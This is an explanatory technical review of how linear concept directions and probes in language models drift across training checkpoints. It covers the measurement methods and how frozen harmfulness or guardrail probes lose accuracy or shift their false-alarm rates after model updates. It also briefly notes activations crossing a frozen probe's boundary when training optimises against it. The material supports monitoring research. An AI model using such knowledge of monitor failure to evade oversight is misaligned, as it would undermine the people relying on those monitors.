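# Stability of Linear Concept Directions Across Pretraining Checkpoints and Continued Pretraining

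## What is a concept direction, and what would it mean for it to stay the same?

A concept direction is a vector in the space of a language model's internal activations along which inputs that involve a concept separate from inputs that do not. Researchers have found such directions for the truth of a statement, the sentiment of a review, the harmfulness of a request and many other concepts. They use them to detect concepts and to steer the model, which means adding the vector to the activations to change what the model writes. But training changes the model's weights, and with them its activations, so a direction measured halfway through training may differ from the one at the end. It may move again if another developer later trains the finished model on code or legal text. How far it moves, and whether a detector built before the move still works afterward, are empirical questions, and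 the answers depend a good deal on what "the same direction" means.

### Activations, probes and directions

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long list of numbers for each token. Such a list is an activation. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the list that passes from layer to layer is the residual stream: each layer adds its output to the list and does not overwrite it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the update for one token at layer *l* as

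h(l) = h(l−1) + Attn(l) + MLP(l)

where Attn is the attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and MLP is a small feed-forward network. The architecture fixes the length of h. It is 3,584 numbers in the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, so each activation is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and "direction" has its ordinary geometric meaning there.

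For example, researchers can find a harmfulness direction by running a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones through the model and recording each request's activation at one chosen layer and token. They then subtract the average harmless activation from the average harmful one. The result, called a difference-of-means direction, points from the centre of the harmless activations to the centre of the harmful ones. Zhao and colleagues obtain their harmfulness direction this way, using harmful instructions from public collections such as AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Projecting a new request's activation onto this direction gives a harmfulness score.

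A linear probe does the same job with a trained classifier. Its score is w·x + b, where x is the activation, w is a vector of weights and b is a constant, and it flags the request when the score passes a threshold. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), Tsatsos fits such a probe by logistic regression on 450 prompts. The weight vector w is also a direction, but it is rarely exactly the difference of means, because logistic regression also accounts for how widely the activations spread along each axis. Tsatsos points out that the score depends only on the component of x along w. In a 4,096-dimensional space, an activation can therefore move any distance in the 4,095 dimensions perpendicular to w without changing its score.

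A direction is also specific to a layer, token position and set of prompts. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the last token of the user's instruction cluster mainly by whether the instruction is harmful, while a few tokens later, at the end of the chat template, they cluster by whether the model will refuse. Harmfulness and refusal are separate concepts with separate directions, so a careless comparison between model versions could pick up one in the first version and the other in the second. To avoid a related problem, Tsatsos feeds every model raw text without chat formatting, so that a base model and its successors process identical tokens.

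What the direction represents depends on the prompts used to compute it. If all the harmful examples contain alarming words and none of the harmless ones do, the vector may track vocabulary rather than harmfulness. XSTest, the prompt set Tsatsos uses for training, guards against this with pairs such as "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?"

### Checkpoints and the stages of training

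A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Developers routinely save checkpoints throughout training, but most publish only the final one. Studying drift requires the intermediate ones too. *Crystal* (2024), which describes a model for language and code, argues that unless developers release them, only groups with the money to pretrain a model can study how training unfolds.

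Much of the material comes from four families of models. The oldest is built on BERT, an encoder model that learns by filling in masked words. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) introduced 25 BERT models that differ only in their random seed, the number that sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples, along with 28 intermediate checkpoints for each of five runs. Pythia, a suite of ten models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, has 154 checkpoints per run: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps until step 143,000. A step is a single update of the weights on about two million tokens. The closely spaced early checkpoints let researchers study the start of training, when activations change fastest. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added nine more seeds for each of five Pythia sizes, up to 410 million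 parameters.

The LLM360 project released more for each run. According to *LLM360* (2023), its first two models have 6.7 billion parameters each: Amber, trained on 1.25 trillion tokens of English, and CrystalCoder, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of English and code. The project publishes every intermediate checkpoint, with the optimizer's internal state where there is one, so that others can resume training partway through. The last family is OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. Its checkpoints can be very closely spaced. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses 37 checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2, one per 1,000 steps over the first 36,000 steps.

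The most recent OLMo release, described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), also follows the usual order of stages. It begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token over up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. Mid-training has the same objective but uses a much smaller mix of 100 billion tokens that the team selected to improve code, mathematics and question answering. Long-context training then teaches the model to handle documents of up to about 65,000 tokens, using 50 billion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and 100 billion for the 32-billion-parameter one. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably act as an assistant.

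Instruction tuning, in the broad sense, turns the base model into an assistant. For Olmo 3, it consists of supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. The stages overlap somewhat, since Olmo 3's mid-training mix already contains some instruction data and worked reasoning. But well over 90% of the base model's training tokens belong to the first stage, so a direction has most of its opportunity to form there.

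In continued pretraining, a developer takes a finished base model and resumes next-token training on new text, such as source code, mathematics or professional literature. The procedure is almost the same as in mid-training, which is a planned part of the original run, but continued pretraining changes a model that its makers, and perhaps the people who fitted probes to it, regarded as complete.

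### Decodable, unchanged, or still readable by the old probe

Suppose a researcher has a harmfulness direction from checkpoint A and wants to know whether it is "stable" at a later checkpoint B. Answering yes could mean three different things.

The weakest sense of staying the same is that the concept can be decoded at both checkpoints. To test this, the researcher fits one probe on activations from A and a second, called a refitted probe, on activations from B, using the same labelled requests. Each probe is then checked on held-out requests at its own checkpoint. Good scores show that a linear readout exists at each checkpoint, but not that it is the same readout. They do not even show that the concept is prominent in the activations, since Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a sufficiently large set of random features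 also permits accurate linear readout.

Another claim is that the direction itself has not changed, so the vectors from A and B point the same way. Testing this requires measuring the angle between them, which no classification score can replace. The remaining claim is that the probe from A, with its weights frozen, still separates harmful from harmless requests when it receives activations from B.

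An example in two dimensions shows how these can differ. At checkpoint A, let the harmful requests centre on the point (2, 0) and the harmless ones on (−2, 0). Both groups are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 horizontally and 0.1 vertically, so each forms a thin horizontal ellipse. The difference of means is (4, 0), and a sensible probe uses the horizontal coordinate as its score. Its AUROC, the probability that a random harmful request outscores a random harmless one, is 0.998, where 0.5 is chance. If the operator accepts false alarms on 1% of harmless requests, the threshold should be about 0.33.

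The table gives three things that could happen by checkpoint B.

| State of the activations | Harmful centre | Harmless centre | Angle to the direction at A | AUROC, refitted probe | AUROC, frozen probe | Harmless requests flagged at the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | 0° | 0.998 | 0.998 | 1% |
| B after a 90° rotation | (0, 2) | (0, −2) | 90° | 0.998 | 0.5 | under 0.1% |
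| B after a 30° rotation | (1.73, 1) | (−1.73, −1) | 30° | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.9% |
| B after a shift to the right | (3, 0) | (−1, 0) | 0° | 0.998 | 0.998 | 9% |

After the 90° rotation, the classes are as far apart as before, and a refitted probe that uses the vertical coordinate separates them just as well, so the concept is decodable at both checkpoints. But the new difference of means, (0, 4), is perpendicular to the old one, and the frozen probe no longer separates the classes. A harmful request that moved from (2.3, 0.1) to (−0.1, 2.3) has dropped in frozen score from 2.3 to −0.1. A harmless request that moved from (−1.8, −0.1) to (0.1, −1.8) now scores higher, at 0.1. Training has moved the concept without erasing it, but the frozen probe alone can't show this. If training had erased the concept, the two clouds would have merged and a refitted probe would fail too.

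The 30° rotation is less intuitive, because the frozen probe works almost as well as before even though the direction has changed. Along the horizontal axis, the gap between the centres shrinks from 4 to 3.46. But the ellipses rotate along with their centres, so their long axis now points partly upwards, and their thin axis, which has hardly any spread, points partly along the horizontal. This reduces the horizontal standard deviation from 1 to 0.87, in almost the same proportion as the gap, so the centres are 3.99 standard deviations apart, compared with 4 before.

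If the clouds had been round, the spread would have stayed at 1 and the frozen probe would have kept cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation. Tsatsos derives this cosine rule for round clouds and uses it as the benchmark for real models, where some probes keep more separation than it predicts. For round clouds, the lost separation would lower the AUROC only from 0.998 to 0.993, because AUROC changes slowly near its maximum. An angle alone is therefore weak evidence that an old probe has failed.

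The shift to the right moves every activation, harmful or harmless, by one unit. The direction and the ranking of requests stay the same, but the false-alarm rate at the old threshold rises from 1% to about 9%. So "the frozen probe still works" can mean either that harmful requests still tend to score above harmless ones, or that the probe with its old threshold still raises about as many alarms as its operator intended. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) distinguishes these two meanings and documents public model updates in which the ranking holds but the false-alarm rate changes.

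### Why it matters to someone who relies on a probe

A team at Google has added probes to production deployments of its Gemini models, according to the acknowledgements of *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). A probe used as a monitor is usually fitted to one version of a model and kept fixed while the model changes. This relies on what Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, calls an implicit contract that the underlying representation will stay the same. Developers can refit the probe for every release, but they then have to extract new activations, validate the result and, if the old labelled requests are no longer available, collect new ones.

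A rise in a frozen probe's average score between two checkpoints is hard to interpret. The model may have come to represent more requests as harmful, or its activations as a whole may have drifted across the probe's boundary. Refitting the probe at each checkpoint can help tell these apart, but the scores are then no longer on a common scale. The problem is worse when training itself uses the probe's score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) includes a case in which activations crossed a frozen probe's boundary within the first few steps of fine-tuning. That case is a poor guide to how fast directions drift in ordinary pretraining, which doesn't optimise against the probe.

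The repair also depends on which claim has failed. If the ranking of requests holds and only the alarm rate has changed, resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts, as Shire and Kim do, can be enough and requires no new labels. If the ranking has collapsed but the concept is still decodable, the operator needs to refit the probe or map the new activations back onto the old ones. If a refitted probe also fails, adjusting the old one will not help at that layer, and the operator has to try other layers or a non-linear detector.

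## How is the drift of a direction between two checkpoints measured?

The simplest measure is the cosine of the angle between the old direction and the new one. Suppose a researcher uses one set of labelled prompts, at one layer and token position, to compute a concept direction v_A at checkpoint A and v_B at checkpoint B. Then

cos θ = (v_A · v_B) / (|v_A| |v_B|)

where the numerator is the dot product and |v| is the length of a vector. A cosine of 1 means that the directions coincide, 0 that they are perpendicular, and −1 that the new direction is the old one reversed. The formula is easy to apply, but a value such as 0.6 is hard to interpret without knowing what chance and sampling noise alone would produce.

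### What counts as a low cosine

In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. For d = 4,096, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.2 between the directions at two checkpoints is almost 13 standard deviations above the random average, but it corresponds to an angle of 78°, and most people would say the direction had moved a long way.

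This chance level is too low because real activations do not fill the space evenly. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) estimated that their data had an effective dimensionality of under 100 in an 8,192-dimensional space. Random directions in 100 dimensions have cosines with a standard deviation of 0.1, so a cosine of 0.2 would be unremarkable.

The cosine between directions for different concepts gives another baseline for judging drift. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained separate probes on OLMo-2 1B for six moral categories, including care, fairness and loyalty. At layer 7, the average cosine between two different categories is 0.26. If the care direction had a cosine of 0.26 with its later version, the two would be only as similar as the directions for two different moral categories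 are on average.

The choice of negative examples also affects the cosine. Reblitz-Richardson built directions for six non-moral concepts, such as sentiment and verb tense. When each concept had its own matched neutral sentences, the average cosine between concepts was 0.013. When all six used the same 40 neutral statements, it rose to 0.53, because every direction contained the same broad contrast with those statements. Similarly, in a drift study that reuses its prompts, a broad difference between the positive and negative texts may persist from checkpoint A to B and keep the cosine high while the part specific to the concept moves.

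The cosine also assumes that each coordinate plays the same role at both checkpoints. This is a reasonable starting assumption within one training run, but the scale of a coordinate can change. When Tsatsos compared a base model with its successor without rescaling, the cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts he left out, because a few coordinates with very large values dominated it. He therefore divides both models' activations by the base model's standard deviation in each coordinate before comparing directions.

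### How much of the angle is noise

Every direction is an estimate from a finite set of prompts. If the true direction is v and the sampling error is e, two estimates of the same direction from separate samples have a cosine of roughly

|v|² / (|v|² + E|e|²)

where E|e|² is the average squared length of the error. This is the noise ceiling, and it can be surprisingly low. Take two round clouds in 4,096 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 and centres 3 apart, and estimate the difference of means from 200 prompts per class. The error has a variance of 2/200 = 0.01 in each coordinate, which adds up to about 41 over all coordinates, while the squared signal is only 9. The expected cosine is 9/50 = 0.18, so a direction that had not moved at all would appear to have turned by 80°. If the clouds spread out in only 100 dimensions, the error shrinks to 1 and the ceiling rises to 0.9.

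Using the same prompts at both checkpoints does not remove the error that comes from the choice of prompts. If the weights stay the same and the fitting procedure has no randomness, the measured cosine is exactly 1, however few prompts are used. But when the weights change, the part of the estimate that is specific to those prompts also moves, and the plain cosine does not separate this movement from movement of the concept.

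Splitting the prompts separates the two. The researcher divides them at random into halves and computes a direction from each half at each checkpoint. The cosine between the two halves at A, r_A, measures how reproducible the direction is there, and r_B does the same at B. The cosine across checkpoints, c_AB, compares the first half at A with the second half at B, and vice versa, so that the two estimates never share a prompt. The corrected cosine is

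c_AB / √(r_A r_B)

The denominator is the geometric mean of the two within-checkpoint cosines. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) derives the same correction for comparing two noisy observers' decisions, assuming their errors are uncorrelated. Using the same half at both checkpoints would break that assumption and could push the corrected value above 1.

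For example, suppose r_A = 0.6, r_B = 0.8 and c_AB = 0.55. The uncorrected cosine of 0.55 corresponds to an angle of about 57°. The ceiling is √(0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69, and dividing by it gives a corrected cosine of about 0.79, or an angle of about 37°.

All these quantities have to come from samples of the same size. Directions from the full prompt set are less noisy than directions from half of it, and the Spearman–Brown formula, which *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies to repeated trials of language models, converts a half-sample value r into a full-sample one:

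r_full = 2r / (1 + r)

In the example, the full-sample values are 0.75 and 0.89, the ceiling is 0.82, and the full-data directions should have a cosine of about 0.65. Dividing 0.65 by the half-sample ceiling of 0.69 would give 0.94, or 21°, and make the direction look far more stable than it is. A single random split is noisy, so the usual practice is to average over many, according to *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026). The correction becomes unreliable when r_A or r_B is near zero, as it may be early in training, because it then divides one small noisy number by another.

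Bootstrapping is an alternative to splitting. Reblitz-Richardson fitted a probe with 2,049 parameters to only 32 training pairs per moral category, each a moral sentence and a matched neutral one. He then drew 32 pairs from these with replacement, refitted the probe, and compared its direction with the one from all the data, repeating this 200 times for each category and layer. The average cosines for the six categories range from 0.74 to 0.79 at layer 0 and from 0.80 to 0.85 at layer 15. He counts a direction as stable if its average cosine is above 0.8. All six fail at layers 0 to 2, and from layer 6 onward all pass except authority at layer 8, with 0.79.

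A cosine of 0.8 is an angle of 37°, which is a lot of movement for a model that has not changed. The true noise ceiling is probably even lower, because a bootstrap resample contains on average about 63% of the original pairs and so differs less from the full set than a fresh sample would. For a difference of means, even pure noise would give a bootstrap cosine of about 0.71, and a bootstrap cosine of 0.8 would correspond to only about 0.44 between two separate samples of the same size. This conversion is inexact for probe weights like Reblitz-Richardson's, and his probes classify unseen pairs almost perfectly, so they certainly capture some signal. But his figures should not be used unadjusted in the denominator of the correction.

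The fitting procedure adds noise of its own. Reblitz-Richardson also tracked the average cosine between the six categories over 37 checkpoints. In an early version, he did not fix the probes' random seed and resumed the run in batches. The values jumped between about 0.28 and 0.38, with spikes every 5,000 steps. The pattern disappeared when he fixed the seed. Without that check, it could easily have looked like a series of sudden reorganisations in the model.

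### From an angle to a detection rate

What an angle costs in accuracy depends on how far apart the classes are. Let d′ be the distance between the mean harmful and mean harmless scores, in units of their common standard deviation. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, the difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one is also normal, with mean d′ and standard deviation √2. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, so

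AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. By the cosine rule for round clouds, a frozen probe keeps a separation of d′ cos θ after the direction has turned by θ. The table starts from d′ = 3.

| Angle | Separation kept | AUROC, frozen probe | Harmful requests caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.00 | 0.98 | 75% |
| 30° | 2.60 | 0.97 | 61% |
| 60° | 1.50 | 0.86 | 20% |
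| 80° | 0.52 | 0.64 | 4% |

The last column assumes that the operator resets the threshold at each angle to keep false alarms at 1%. Its values fall much faster than AUROC, which averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would use. A 30° turn lowers AUROC by about 0.02 but raises the share of harmful requests that get through from 25% to 39%.

Real activations break the assumptions behind this table, above all that the clouds are round. As the thin ellipses showed earlier, a frozen probe can lose almost nothing at 30° if the data hardly vary along the axis that turns towards the probe. A probe can also lose much more than it would on round clouds. Suppose the classes are 3 apart along an axis with a standard deviation of 1, and a perpendicular axis unrelated to the concept has a standard deviation of 10. If the whole cloud turns by 30°, part of the high-variance axis lies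 along the old probe. The gap between the means shrinks to 2.6, but the standard deviation of the scores rises from 1 to 5.1, and the AUROC falls to 0.64. Round clouds would have to turn by 80° to produce the same loss. This case may well matter for truth probes, because Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues found that true and false statements intermingle along the highest-variance directions in Llama-3.3-70B and separate along lower-variance ones.

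Measured losses so far are smaller than the table predicts. Tsatsos converts AUROC back into separation with d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC) and divides the frozen probe's value by that of a probe refitted to the new model. In four models distilled from their bases, the frozen probes keep 88% to 98% of the available separation, compared with the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. He treats the pattern as exploratory because the study covers only four model families and the error margins are wide. The pattern also does not hold consistently for instruction-tuned models.

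The classes may also have unequal spreads or skewed scores, in which case no single d′ describes them. The value of d′ can change between checkpoints too, since a concept can become easier to separate while its direction rotates.

### Frozen and refitted probes side by side

The most direct way to test whether an old probe still works is to run it on a later checkpoint's activations. With several checkpoints, the results form a matrix of AUROCs, all measured on the same held-out prompts. Each row is a probe fitted at one checkpoint, and each column is a checkpoint that supplies the activations. The diagonal shows how well the concept can be decoded at each checkpoint by a probe fitted there, and the other cells show how well a probe works when it is applied unchanged to a different checkpoint.

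The example below uses invented values and the formula for round clouds. The separation a refitted probe can achieve grows from 1 at an early checkpoint to 2.5 in the middle of training and 3 at the end. The direction turns by 60° from early to middle, 20° from middle to final, and 70° from early to final.

| Probe fitted at | Tested on early | Tested on middle | Tested on final |
|---|---|---|---|
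| Early | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Middle | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Final | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Comparing a frozen probe with the refitted probe in the same column isolates drift. On the middle checkpoint, the early probe scores 0.81 and a refitted probe scores 0.96, so the early probe captures only half of the available separation. Comparing scores along the row would miss this drift, because the early probe does better on the middle checkpoint than on its own, where it scores 0.76. The matrix is also asymmetric, because a late probe has less separation to work with on an early checkpoint.

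The matrix does not show changes in the false-alarm rate, which can rise while the AUROC holds, as in the earlier example of a uniform shift. If t is the threshold and harmless scores have mean m and standard deviation s, the false-alarm rate is

1 − Φ((t − m)/s)

A threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless mean gives a 1% false positive rate. Stretching the scores can raise this rate, as shifting them can. If training stretches all scores by 50% around the harmless mean, the rate rises to 6%, but the AUROC doesn't change.

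A change in either the text or the model can cause such a failure. Reblitz-Richardson applied probes fitted on short declarative sentences to narrative dilemmas in the same model. The probes' directions ranked the moral text above its neutral partner in more than 90% of pairs, yet the authority and loyalty probes were nearly useless at their original thresholds. Tsatsos kept the text the same and changed the model. Probes from the base models flagged 29% to 42% of benign but alarming prompts there, and the same probes at the same threshold flagged 38% to 68% when applied to the distilled successors. The AUROC for telling those prompts from toxic ones changed by at most 0.042. A drift study meant to inform monitoring should report false alarms and detections at a fixed threshold alongside the matrix.

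### Why two kinds of direction can drift differently

A difference-of-means vector and the weights of a logistic regression can disagree about drift on identical data. If δ is the difference of means, then for roughly normal classes with similar spreads, logistic regression approximates the Fisher direction

w = Σ⁻¹ δ

where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how strongly each coordinate varies and how coordinates vary together. The inverse gives less weight to noisy axes.

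Suppose the class centres differ by (1, 1) at both checkpoints. At checkpoint A both axes have a variance of 1, so the logistic direction w also points along (1, 1). By checkpoint B the variance of the second axis has grown to 9, so w points along (1, 0.11). It has turned by 39°, although the difference of means has not changed. The difference of means can also turn while w barely moves. If the variances are 1 and 100 at both checkpoints and the difference of means goes from (1, 0) to (1, 1), it turns by 45° while w turns by less than 1°.

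Within a single model, Reblitz-Richardson found an average cosine of 0.67 to 0.72 between probe weights and the difference of means for each of his six moral categories, which is an angle of 44° to 48°. A study that fits a logistic probe at one checkpoint and uses a difference of means at the next could therefore report a 45° turn even if the model had not changed.

Logistic weights are also harder to estimate when there are fewer prompts than dimensions. Many weight vectors then classify the training data perfectly, and the one that training finds depends on the regularisation and the starting weights. Tsatsos therefore treats his cosines between two models' weights as lower bounds on agreement. Difference-of-means directions are suited to measuring how the class centres have moved, and probe weights to studying what a deployed classifier uses.

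### Weighting the cosine by the data

Plain cosine gives every dimension equal weight, but a probe's weights along an axis on which activations barely vary have almost no effect on its scores. The Mahalanobis cosine corrects for this:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / √((w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Here Σ is the covariance of all test activations, with both classes pooled. The result is the correlation between the scores the two probes assign to the same test prompts.

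Mahalanobis cosine and plain cosine can give very different results. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 along the first axis and 0.1 along the second, with no correlation between them. The probes (1, 10) and (1, −10) look nearly opposite by plain cosine, which is −0.98, but their Mahalanobis cosine is +0.98 because the first axis produces nearly all the variation in both sets of scores.

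Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues tested how well each measure predicts whether a probe for one kind of truth works on another. They trained logistic probes on Llama-3.3-70B using several datasets, including statements true by definition, empirical facts, claims about fiction, and sycophantic answers in which the model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. For each pair of datasets, they compared the similarity of the two probes with the AUROC of the first probe on the second dataset. A linear fit on Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 56% for plain cosine. Plain cosine was near zero for most pairs and did not distinguish the transfer from definitional to empirical truth (AUROC 0.99) from the transfer from sycophancy to definitional truth (AUROC 0.60).

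A follow-up by Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explains the near-straight line. Let s be the separation that the old probe achieves on the new data, which is the same quantity as d′ cos θ for round clouds. AUROC is Φ(s/√2), as before. If the best possible probe separates the new classes very widely, the Mahalanobis cosine between the old probe and that best probe is approximately

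s / √(4 + s²)

Both expressions rise steeply near zero and flatten as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. For small values, AUROC is about 0.5 plus 0.56 times the cosine. The follow-up reports an R² above 0.93 in each of three models and across several layers and types of concept, while the R² for plain cosine falls as low as 0.06.

The relation has limits that matter for drift. R² fell to 0.79 when Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte replaced the reference probe with a difference of means, and to 0.83 when they used the within-class covariance instead of the total covariance. In simulations, strongly unequal class sizes reduced it to 0.84. The slope of the line also varied between tasks whose classes were hard to separate, and a concept's classes could easily be hard to separate at an early checkpoint.

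The R² of 0.98 was measured across domains in one model with fixed weights, and neither R² comes from a comparison of checkpoints. The relation may well carry over to checkpoints, because the algebra is the same whether the new activations come from new weights or new text, but this needs its own test. To test whether an old probe reads checkpoint B, a researcher should compute Σ from B. The measure also needs labelled prompts at B to fit the reference probe, and with those labels the researcher can compute the frozen probe's AUROC directly. The measure is therefore mainly useful as a diagnostic in a drift study. A low plain cosine with a high Mahalanobis cosine means that the weights changed mostly along axes where the activations hardly vary.

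### Concepts that take up several dimensions

A single vector cannot describe every concept. A probe for parts of speech, for instance, has one weight vector per class, and together these vectors span a subspace. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*, compare such subspaces across BERT checkpoints using principal angles. They first turn each probe's weight matrix into an orthonormal basis, a set of perpendicular vectors of length 1 that spans the same subspace. With these bases as the columns of Q_A and Q_B, they compute

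M = Q_Aᵀ Q_B = U S Vᵀ

θ_i = arccos(σ_i)

where the second form of M is its singular value decomposition and the σ_i are the singular values on the diagonal of S. The largest singular value gives the smallest angle between any direction in the first subspace and any direction in the second. Each later one gives the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to those already matched. Two planes that share an axis but tilt away from each other by 40° have principal angles of 0° and 40°.

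The angles do not depend on which vectors describe each subspace, so rescaling a probe's weights or swapping its classes does not change them. Computing them also requires no activations once the probes are trained. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues chose them over methods based on correlated activations partly for that reason, because they wanted to compare tasks whose datasets contain different sentences.

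Because of that invariance, a direction that flips its sign has a principal angle of 0°, even though a frozen probe would now rank every harmless request above every harmful one if the classes were well separated. The angle expected by chance also depends on the number of dimensions. In a 4,096-dimensional space, the closest directions in two random 50-dimensional subspaces are only about 77° apart, so angles from tasks with different numbers of classes are not directly comparable. Averaging the angles can also hide that one part of a subspace stayed still while another moved.

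In the BERT study, each probe takes a weighted mix of all layers as input and learns the weights along with its other parameters. If the best mix changes between checkpoints, part of the measured angle may come from reading different layers. Sampling noise inflates principal angles as it does ordinary ones, so they should also be compared with a split-half ceiling.

### Testing for one shared rotation

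If training rotated the entire activation space rigidly, every concept direction would drift, but all of them would drift together, and a single correction would repair every probe. Orthogonal Procrustes analysis tests for this. Let X_A and X_B hold the activations for the same n texts at the two checkpoints, one text per row, after subtracting each checkpoint's mean. The analysis finds the rotation or reflection R that minimises

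‖X_A R − X_B‖²

which is the total squared distance between the mapped old activations and the new ones. The solution comes from another singular value decomposition: if X_Aᵀ X_B = U S Vᵀ, then R = U Vᵀ.

The researcher then applies R to the old direction and compares the result with the new one. If the drift is one shared rotation, the corrected cosine should rise to about 1 for every concept, and the mapped probes should match the AUROC of refitted probes. If the cosine rises for only some concepts, part of the change is concept-specific.

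This test is easy to pass by accident. Any direction can be rotated onto any other, so success on a single concept proves nothing. In 4,096 dimensions, the rotation R has about 8.4 million free parameters, which a few hundred labelled prompts can't determine. R should be fitted on a large amount of general text and tested on several concepts whose prompts were not used in the fit.

A simpler check, which needs no fitting, is to compute the cosines among several concept directions at A and again at B, because a rigid rotation preserves the angles between concepts. In Reblitz-Richardson's series of checkpoints, the average cosine among the six moral categories falls from 0.34 at step 5,000 to 0.29 at step 36,000. A shared rotation would have left it unchanged, so the directions also moved relative to one another, unless the probes merely became noisier over the same period. Tsatsos found that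 directions for unrelated labels turn by about as much as the harmfulness direction, but this doesn't show whether they share a rotation, because directions can turn by equal amounts while the angles between them change.

Procrustes analysis also misses any change that stretches the space or adds something new to it. Crosscoders, which learn one dictionary of features for several checkpoints, can detect features that appear or disappear between them.

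## When does a concept become readable, and what does a high probe score prove?

A direction can only drift once it exists, so researchers studying drift need to know when the concept first becomes decodable. They refit the probe at every checkpoint and look for the point where its accuracy rises sharply. For several concepts, this happens within the first 1% of pretraining. But a high score at that stage may only mean that the activations encode which words a sentence contains, not that they represent the concept.

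### The early rise in accuracy

In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, an early study of this kind, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) probed all 360 checkpoints of Amber, LLM360's English model. They used five datasets: true and false answers to questions, toxic and benign statements about minorities, privacy violations, stereotypes, and sentences with the case of some letters randomly changed. For each dataset, they trained a linear classifier on the last token's activation at each of 32 layers of every checkpoint. Accuracy rose early in training and then fluctuated for the rest of the run. It was highest in the middle layers.

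Amber's checkpoints are too far apart to show how the rise begins. Its 360 checkpoints are spread over 1.25 trillion tokens, so the first comes after about 3.5 billion. Qian and colleagues ran into this limit when they estimated how strongly each layer's activations depend on those of the first layer. They expected this dependence to rise and then fall, but they saw only the fall in the published checkpoints. When they repeated the start of training from random weights and saved checkpoints more often, they found the rise.

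Reblitz-Richardson studied this period more closely, using 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B. They cover about 76 billion tokens, or 3.5% of the finished model's training tokens, and 1,000 steps correspond to 2.1 billion tokens. He built four sets of sentence pairs. Moral pairs differ in one loaded word ("She betrayed the woman", "She greeted the woman"), and sentiment pairs differ in one adjective. In compositional moral pairs, the action stays the same, but a milder word changes its moral meaning, as when someone lies to her parents to protect her brother or to humiliate him. Syntax pairs contrast a correct sentence with an ungrammatical version.

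For each set, he averaged the activations over all the tokens in each sentence and trained a separate linear probe at each of the 16 layers. He defined onset as the first checkpoint at which mean accuracy across layers reached 0.70. The last column of the table gives the score of a classifier that has no access to the model and uses only word counts, weighting rarer words more heavily.

| Sentence pairs | Onset step | Accuracy at onset | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Word-count classifier |
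|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Sentiment | 2,000 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Compositional moral | 5,000 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Syntax | 6,000 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

The moral-word probe reaches close to 95% accuracy by step 4,000, after about 8 billion tokens, and hardly changes over the remaining 32,000 steps. The moral-word and sentiment probes improve abruptly, while the other two take several thousand steps to pass the threshold. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also describe learning phases in BERT.

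The order of the last two onsets is uncertain. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the compositional experiment with four random seeds, which gave onsets at steps 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000, so two of the four come after the syntax onset. He ran the other three probes with only one seed. The gap between 1,000 and 5,000 steps is easier to trust, but the sentences may have caused it.

### Vocabulary as an explanation

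Without exception, the easier a dataset is to classify from its words alone, the earlier the probe on the model's activations passes the threshold. At step 1,000, the moral-word probe has an accuracy of 0.76, below the word-count classifier's 0.86. Its onset therefore shows that moral vocabulary has become linearly separable from neutral vocabulary, which is also how Reblitz-Richardson interprets it. By step 36,000, all four probes beat word counts by 0.10 to 0.18, with the smallest margin for moral words.

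The same objection applies to the Amber datasets. A program could detect many of the random changes of letter case from the spelling alone, without a language model. For truthfulness, Qian and colleagues describe a random split of their data, which can put different answers to the same question into the training and test sets. The early rise in accuracy they report could therefore reflect several kinds of learning, some shallow.

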